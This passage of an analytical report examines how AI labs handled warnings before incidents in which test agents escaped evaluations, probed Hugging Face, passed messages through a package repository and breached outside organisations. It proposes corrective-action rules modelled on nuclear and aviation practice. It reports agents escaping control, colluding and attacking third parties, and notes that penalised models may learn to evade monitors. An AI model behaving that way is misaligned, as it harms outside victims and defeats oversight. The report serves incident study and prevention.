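No published evidence connects schedule pressure to the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. Pressure could explain the quick restart, but so could the engineers' belief that they had fixed the problem. OpenAI has since paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, so it does not always put commercial interests first. However, it made these later decisions after public criticism and official investigations, when continuing would have harmed the company much more than in June. They are therefore weak evidence of how it weighed delay against risk at that time.

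Pressure can also affect decisions without anyone consciously choosing speed over safety. Vaughan found that the schedule had shaped what everyone regarded as a normal amount of risk long before the night of the decision. She rejected the view that NASA's managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

### Hindsight

All these explanations assume that the warnings were clear enough to act on, but people who know the outcome are bad judges of that. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). His participants read a short account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Falsely telling people that the Gurkhas had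 won also raised their estimate for that outcome, from 21% to 38%.

In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still gave the reported outcome too high a probability, so people evidently can't ignore what they know just by trying.

Wohlstetter reached a similar conclusion about Pearl Harbor. The signals that pointed to Hawaii seem obvious now because everyone knows which ones to look at. At the time, officials were also receiving plausible signs of attacks elsewhere and much irrelevant material. She argued that they had the relevant information but were surprised because they had too much irrelevant information as well.

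The objection that warnings look clear only in hindsight is a strong one against OpenAI's critics. In September, when people knew from the breach what to look for, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale Collective called the agents' May probing of Hugging Face a "clear warning sign", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before major hack*. In May, there was no known case of a group of agents attacking another company on its own initiative. The usual list of signals, from the notes in May to the outage in July, also leaves out every other oddity that staff saw in those weeks. If there were hundreds, these few would have been much harder to pick out than they now seem.

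Some of the criticism still holds, because a process can be judged by whether anyone searched, regardless of what the search would have found. A doctor who prescribes penicillin without checking the patient's record for allergies has made a mistake even if the patient turns out not to be allergic. Similarly, whether anyone looked for earlier problems with Artifactory before restarting the evaluations on 7 July does not depend on what happened on 11 July. Choosing the search term required no foresight either, since Artifactory was the service that had just failed.

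Even this standard does not remove hindsight entirely. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Investigators who know about the breach may likewise judge the restart too harshly, even if they try to look only at the procedure.

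Critics can use the reply to show that restarting without a search was careless, but not that the carelessness contributed to the breach. It could have contributed only if a search would have turned up the board and the leaders would have taken it more seriously than the responders did on 27 June. The reply doesn't apply to those responders, because they did look.

### How often this happens

The claim that companies "often" leave warnings unread may mean that many harmful incidents followed an unread warning, or that a large share of all warnings go unread. The first can be true even if the second is false, because a company may act on hundreds of warnings and miss the one that preceded an incident.

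A handful of documented cases involving AI agents support the first meaning, most clearly the restart at OpenAI. At Anthropic, nobody examined the transcript of the January breach for about seven months, and in that time the company's models broke into the systems of three more organisations. Reading it might have prompted Anthropic to check what its other evaluations could reach, though the January runs were a separate set. The PocketOS deletion is weaker evidence because the company's founder has not said whether he had seen the public warning about Cursor's agents.

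OpenAI's review of its internal logs may turn up more cases. The Straits Times' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity as user data leak emerges* cites an estimate that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents of undesirable behaviour by its agents by mid-September. The number kept rising as teams went through the logs, and OpenAI expected the review to take months. These incidents show that logs can hold evidence of misbehaviour for a long time before anyone looks. An incident counts as an unread warning only if reading its record could have prevented a later, more serious harm, and nobody has shown this for most of them.

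Outsiders can't count how many incidents involved a warning, because companies often don't fully disclose the root cause. They did not do so for about 45 of the 59 incidents in the ledger that IT Brew describes. On 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained to Sam Altman that OpenAI had failed to release the logs the congressman had asked for.

There is even less evidence for the second meaning, because no company has published how many warnings its staff read and acted on. When a warning leads someone to stop a run, there is usually nothing for a journalist to report. The one public success is the escape that OpenAI's monitor flagged during a training run in September, and there may be thousands more or hardly any.

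A fair test would compare the records leading up to harmful incidents with those leading up to comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose investigators found a warning before 8 out of 10 breaches. If they also found similar warnings before 75 out of 100 uneventful evaluations, the warnings would barely distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones. If they found them before only 5 of the 100, ignoring such a warning would be much harder to defend. No company has published this comparison for AI agents.

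## Rules for acting on recorded warnings

Some warnings at OpenAI never reached the people who could act on them, and others reached them but led to no change. To do better, a company has to decide in advance who is responsible for responding to each recorded warning, by when, and what happens if nobody responds.

### From record to decision

Each record needs one named person as its owner. If a team or shared mailbox owns it, everyone can assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem. The owner should be able to hand the record over only to someone who accepts it, which matters most when shifts change.

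The owner also needs a deadline, which works only if missing it has a consequence. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they are still unsure after 30 minutes. For lesser problems, a company could send the record to the owner's manager after a week and exclude the affected service from any restart until someone closes the record.

The owner should close a record only with a written reason that a colleague can check. The valid reasons are that the event did not happen, that it was permitted, that staff have fixed its cause, or that a named person has accepted the risk. "Port sweeps are normal in a hacking test" is not one of these reasons. To close the alert of 27 June as permitted, the responders would have needed an instruction that allowed agents to scan OpenAI's research network, and there probably wasn't one.

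Before work starts or resumes, someone should search for earlier records, including closed ones, about the same service, model and type of behaviour. They should list the records they find, or note that there were none, so that a later investigator knows the search was done.

The person on duty needs authority to stop a run without asking anyone, and should face no penalty if the stop proves needless. Resuming should require someone more senior. *Who Decides Which Systems Come Back First After An Attack?* (2026), advice on ordinary cyber-attacks from the law firm A&O Shearman, recommends that business leaders be responsible for decisions about restoring systems, and warns that waiting for complete certainty can do more harm than taking a well-judged risk. This makes sense when a company restores its own systems and bears most of the loss if it moves too soon. When an AI company restarts its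 agents, outsiders may bear the loss, as Hugging Face did, so someone who is not responsible for the schedule should also have to agree to the restart.

An order to stop an agent also has to work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which staff tell a group of agents to stop and then check that none is still active or still has access to any system. According to OpenAI, its staff had reported by 23 July that all work involving the research model's family was shut down, but they found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. Isolating one machine may not be enough, because an agent can have access to several services. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop therefore discussed containing agents by withdrawing their permissions.

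### The US guidance of October 2026

In voluntary guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend severity scores for incidents and near misses, and a control policy, enforced by software, that sets the response to defined scenarios in advance. They also recommend that operators hold drills and be able to end an agent's activity quickly after a near miss.

The Vanguard USA recommends that shutdown policies cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that break down or are tampered with. Covering monitor failures helps only if the company notices them, and Anthropic took eleven months to notice that the classifier on its contractor platforms was down. After an incident, operators should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and investigate whether those agents were also involved.

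The National Law Review lists what the agencies recommend before agents resume work:

- rebuild the system from versions known to be clean, and patch or report the flaws that the agent exploited
- confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work
- check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions
- document the decision to resume and the risk that remains

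OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July partly satisfied the first of these. A replay would have confirmed only that the June route to administrator access was closed, and the agents got out on 8 July by a different route. Replaying the incident against the monitors would have been more useful, because nobody was running a monitor on the agents' reasoning.

Operators should also carry out a structured risk assessment before training runs, evaluations or deployments, and start or resume only when senior leadership judges the risk acceptable. One assessment can cover several runs to keep the work manageable, but staff then need a rule for when new evidence makes it out of date. An alert like the one on 27 June should count as such evidence.

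If an incident happens during training, the agencies advise recovering in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. A model penalised whenever a monitor catches it may learn to evade the monitor.

The National Law Review's summary of the ten practices does not mention a deadline for closing a record or a search of older records. A company could therefore follow every practice in the summary and still restart an agent without finding an alert from the week before.

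### Outside victims

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, the Mitiga executive objects that none of the organisations harmed by test agents between July and October were in that main audience. He adds that the monitoring practice covers the model, harness, host and network but omits identity, the layer where a victim can see what an agent's credentials did. The agencies tell developers to revoke only the credentials they control, so victims have to find and cancel the rest themselves.

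Late notification can leave victims without evidence, because many organisations keep audit logs for only 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia of the breach of its Medicare portal 84 days afterwards, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. With a 90-day limit, a victim notified after 84 days has less than a week to save the logs, and one notified after four months has already lost them.

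The criticism is partly unfair, because the agencies do recommend notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised and sharing timelines and transcripts with them. But victims have no say in when this happens. A fixed deadline for notice would help more than widening the intended audience, and customers can write such a deadline into their contracts. NIST may address some of these gaps later, since ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions possible future phases on agents.

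### OpenAI's escalation protocol

In August, OpenAI announced that it would add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will define which behaviours require escalation, how to respond at each severity level, and which teams must take part. It will also specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve restoration. It will apply to employees' observations as well as automated alerts, so it would have covered the observation of late May.

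These plans address the right problems, particularly who approves a restart. However, OpenAI described them as future steps and is not known to have published the finished protocol.

The evidence of its use since September is indirect. Staff responded within minutes to the escape during training that month, and the decisions to pause training and withhold GPT-6.1 Astra show that someone at OpenAI can stop expensive work and does. None of the public accounts includes the severity level, the owner of the alert or the written reason for resuming. The accounts show faster detection and a greater willingness to stop, but not whether a minor record now reaches the person who approves a restart.

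OpenAI changed how it restarts work after the breach. It decided whether each model could return workload by workload, set conditions on network access, monitoring and review, and did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations to resume. By contrast, the cyber evaluations had resumed on 7 July, within two days of the discovery that agents had taken over Artifactory.

### Corrective action at nuclear plants

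US nuclear plants have been legally required to act on recorded problems since 1970. A federal regulation (10 CFR Part 50, Appendix B, Criterion XVI) requires measures to ensure that failures, defects and deviations are "promptly identified and corrected". For significant problems, the operator must also determine the cause, act "to preclude repetition", and report the cause and the action to management.

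Any worker at a nuclear plant can write a condition report. Staff rank it by importance, assign it to a department and set a due date. A plant can collect thousands of these reports a year, most of them minor. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors stationed at the plant review new reports and look for trends, and visiting teams periodically examine the whole programme.

An operator that ignores a problem risks a citation, a fine, extra inspections or, in serious cases, an order to shut down. Under its enforcement policy, the NRC generally does not issue a formal notice for a less serious violation if the operator has entered it in the programme and corrects it within a reasonable time. Recording a problem is therefore safer for the operator than hiding it, while many AI companies think the opposite is true for them.

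Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from several per reactor per year in the early 1980s to fewer than one. The programmes probably contributed, but plants also improved their training and equipment after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which happened nine years after the rule came in.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how such a programme can fail. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold back the pressure. Staff had been cleaning boric acid off the air coolers for years, and from 1999 they repeatedly had to replace clogged filters in the radiation monitors, but they treated these signs of the leak as maintenance work. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force concluded in 2002 that the damage had been preventable and that the commission had failed to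 put together information it already had.

The restart took two years. An NRC panel worked through a checklist that covered the new lid, the corrective-action programme and the plant's management, and the commission approved the restart in March 2004. The panel did not consider a new lid sufficient and also asked why staff had missed the signs. The same principle applies to an AI evaluation, although it does not need two years of review.

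### Aviation's reports and recommendations

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the regulator that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its analysts read each report, remove names and send alerts to whoever might fix the problem, but the recipients have no duty to act.

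The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is part of the Department of Transportation. Under 49 U.S.C. 1135, the Secretary of Transportation must answer each NTSB recommendation to the department in writing within 90 days, giving a timetable for carrying it out or the reasons for refusing. The board publishes its rating of the response, such as "Open – Unacceptable Response", and continues to track the recommendation.

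| | Nuclear corrective action | Confidential reports to NASA | NTSB recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must respond | The plant's operator | Nobody | The Secretary of Transportation, for those sent to the department |
| Deadline | "Promptly"; the operator sets dates | None | 90 days for a written answer |
| If the response is inadequate | Citation, fine or shutdown | No penalty | A public rating, but no penalty |
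| Evidence that it works | Fewer unplanned shutdowns, with several possible causes | Pilots have kept reporting for fifty years | Recipients have adopted over 80%, by the board's count |

A high adoption rate shows that recipients act on recommendations, but it doesn't measure how many accidents this prevents. Action can also be slow. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended measures against explosive vapour in aircraft fuel tanks in December 1996, after the loss of TWA Flight 800, but the Federal Aviation Administration didn't issue its rule until July 2008.

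Collecting records may not prevent an accident if nobody searches them. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. In March, the NTSB reported that existing data contained 15,214 cases since October 2021 in which an airliner and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport. In 85 of those cases, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Those 85 cases would have been a strong reason to move the helicopter route, but the FAA restricted it only after the collision.

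### METR's case for independent investigations

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. METR proposed this in July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

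An investigation would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether the agents colluded or deceived people, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes address that cause.

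For this, METR says investigators need to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts or use the original environments
- interview staff
- search the training data with automated classifiers to see how often similar incidents occurred

Investigators could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower one first.

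The August inquiry by Wijk and colleagues met only some of these conditions, and its scope excluded OpenAI's own response. METR would be an obvious candidate to carry out the investigations it recommends, but the case for them applies to any outside investigator, because a company that investigates itself chooses which questions to answer.

The proposal has two gaps. Its central questions concern the agents' "motives" and training, so an investigator could answer them all without learning why staff let the run of 27 June continue. The staff interviews METR demands should therefore include the people who handled alerts and approved restarts. The company should also be required to respond to the findings. The NTSB's 90-day rule would work well here because it requires the recipient to give reasons without giving the investigator control over the company.

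### The restart of 7 July

A reviewer deciding whether to approve the return of OpenAI's cyber evaluations would have needed answers to these questions. The last two columns rely on OpenAI's later account of what its staff had found or could have checked.

| Question | Answerable on 7 July? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff closed the route to administrator access? | Yes | Yes, for the known route |
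| Has this service been involved in earlier alerts? | Yes, for 27 June; uncertain for May | Yes |
| What were agents using it for, apart from fetching software? | Yes, from the June investigation | Exchanging messages and getting into the network |
| Have agents done the same on other installations? | Perhaps, by searching them | Yes; they exchanged messages on a second one from 17 June |
| Could they get out by another route? | No, because the flaw was still unknown | Yes |
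| Will the same models face the same unsolved tasks? | Yes | Yes |
| Would anyone notice a repeat quickly? | Yes, by checking which monitors were on | Probably not |
| Can staff stop all the runs at once? | Yes, by a drill | Not quickly, judging by 19 July |
| Who accepts the remaining risk? | Yes | OpenAI has not said |

The reviewer could not have known about the flaw that let the agents out on 8 July. But the agents had just found a previously unknown flaw in the same software, so a careful reviewer would have assumed there might be another. The US agencies now recommend making that assumption for all such agents.

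The answers about monitoring and earlier alerts would have justified a delay even if nobody had predicted that the agents would attack another company. The reviewer could have let the evaluations resume with chain-of-thought monitoring switched on, or with a fixed set of software packages in place of a repository connected to the internet. Either condition would have taken some time and computing power, but OpenAI could still have measured what its models could do.

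A reviewer under pressure might have approved the restart anyway. The written answers would then have shown that OpenAI accepted a known risk, and who accepted it.

### Needless stops, box-ticking and silence

Rules like these will stop some safe work. If a company resumes agent runs after a security incident 50 times a year, and each review takes two people four hours, the reviews will take 400 hours a year, less than a quarter of one employee's time. The company could lose far more from delays to the runs, so it should reserve the full review for restarts after a security incident or a serious alert, and let routine restarts go ahead after a quick search.

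Good records can also reduce how much has to be stopped. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations which cannot tell how far an incident extends may end up suspending entire systems. If staff know which agents shared a credential or a service, they can stop those agents and leave the rest running.

Box-ticking is hard to prevent when staff must explain every alert they close. Someone with forty alerts to close before the end of a shift will soon find a stock phrase that satisfies the form. Nuclear plants have struggled with volume too, and in 2016 their trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, issued guidance meant to keep minor items from crowding out important ones. An AI company should require a full explanation only above a certain severity. Each month, someone from another team should check a random sample of closed records against the logs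 and reopen any whose stated reason they cannot confirm.

The most serious objection is that staff will record less if every record creates work or evidence against them. This applies to observations like the one in late May, which may reach the company only if an employee chooses to report them, but not to automatic logs. Aviation addressed the problem by having pilots report to NASA rather than directly to their regulator, and federal rules forbid nuclear operators to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns. AI companies could promise not to discipline staff for honest mistakes they report, and let them file a two-line note that somebody else turns into a full record.

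Legal precautions may also make past warnings harder to find. The National Law Review advises companies to consider running investigations and after-action reports under a lawyer's direction, which can protect them from disclosure in court. If engineers can't access those reports either, the next reviewer's search will miss them. Companies can keep the facts of an event in an ordinary record and limit the protected report to legal analysis.

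### Measuring whether the rules work

The most direct measure is the repeat rate, the share of closed records followed within, say, 90 days by another record of the same behaviour. OpenAI detected four signs of trouble with Artifactory, and each of the first three was followed by another within about five weeks. A company can lower its reported repeat rate by defining "the same behaviour" narrowly, so an outsider should see the definition along with the figure.

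If the company closes only a few dozen records a quarter, the rate can also halve by chance.

The share of alerts closed with a reason that a second reader could confirm is more informative than the share closed with any written reason, which is easy to count but also easy to push to 100%. A company should also track how often reviewers searched old records before a restart and how often the search changed their decision. If searches never change a decision in hundreds of restarts, either the searches are poor or the rule requiring them covers too many safe restarts.

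Drills can measure how quickly staff can stop a run. OpenAI's staff took hours to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, and a drill would show whether they can now begin within minutes. The company can also test its review process by placing a harmless test record in its files shortly before a restart and checking whether the reviewer finds it.

The company can detect under-reporting by comparing the number of staff reports per 10,000 agent runs with the results of random log checks. If reports fall while the checks find as much misbehaviour as before, staff are reporting less of it.
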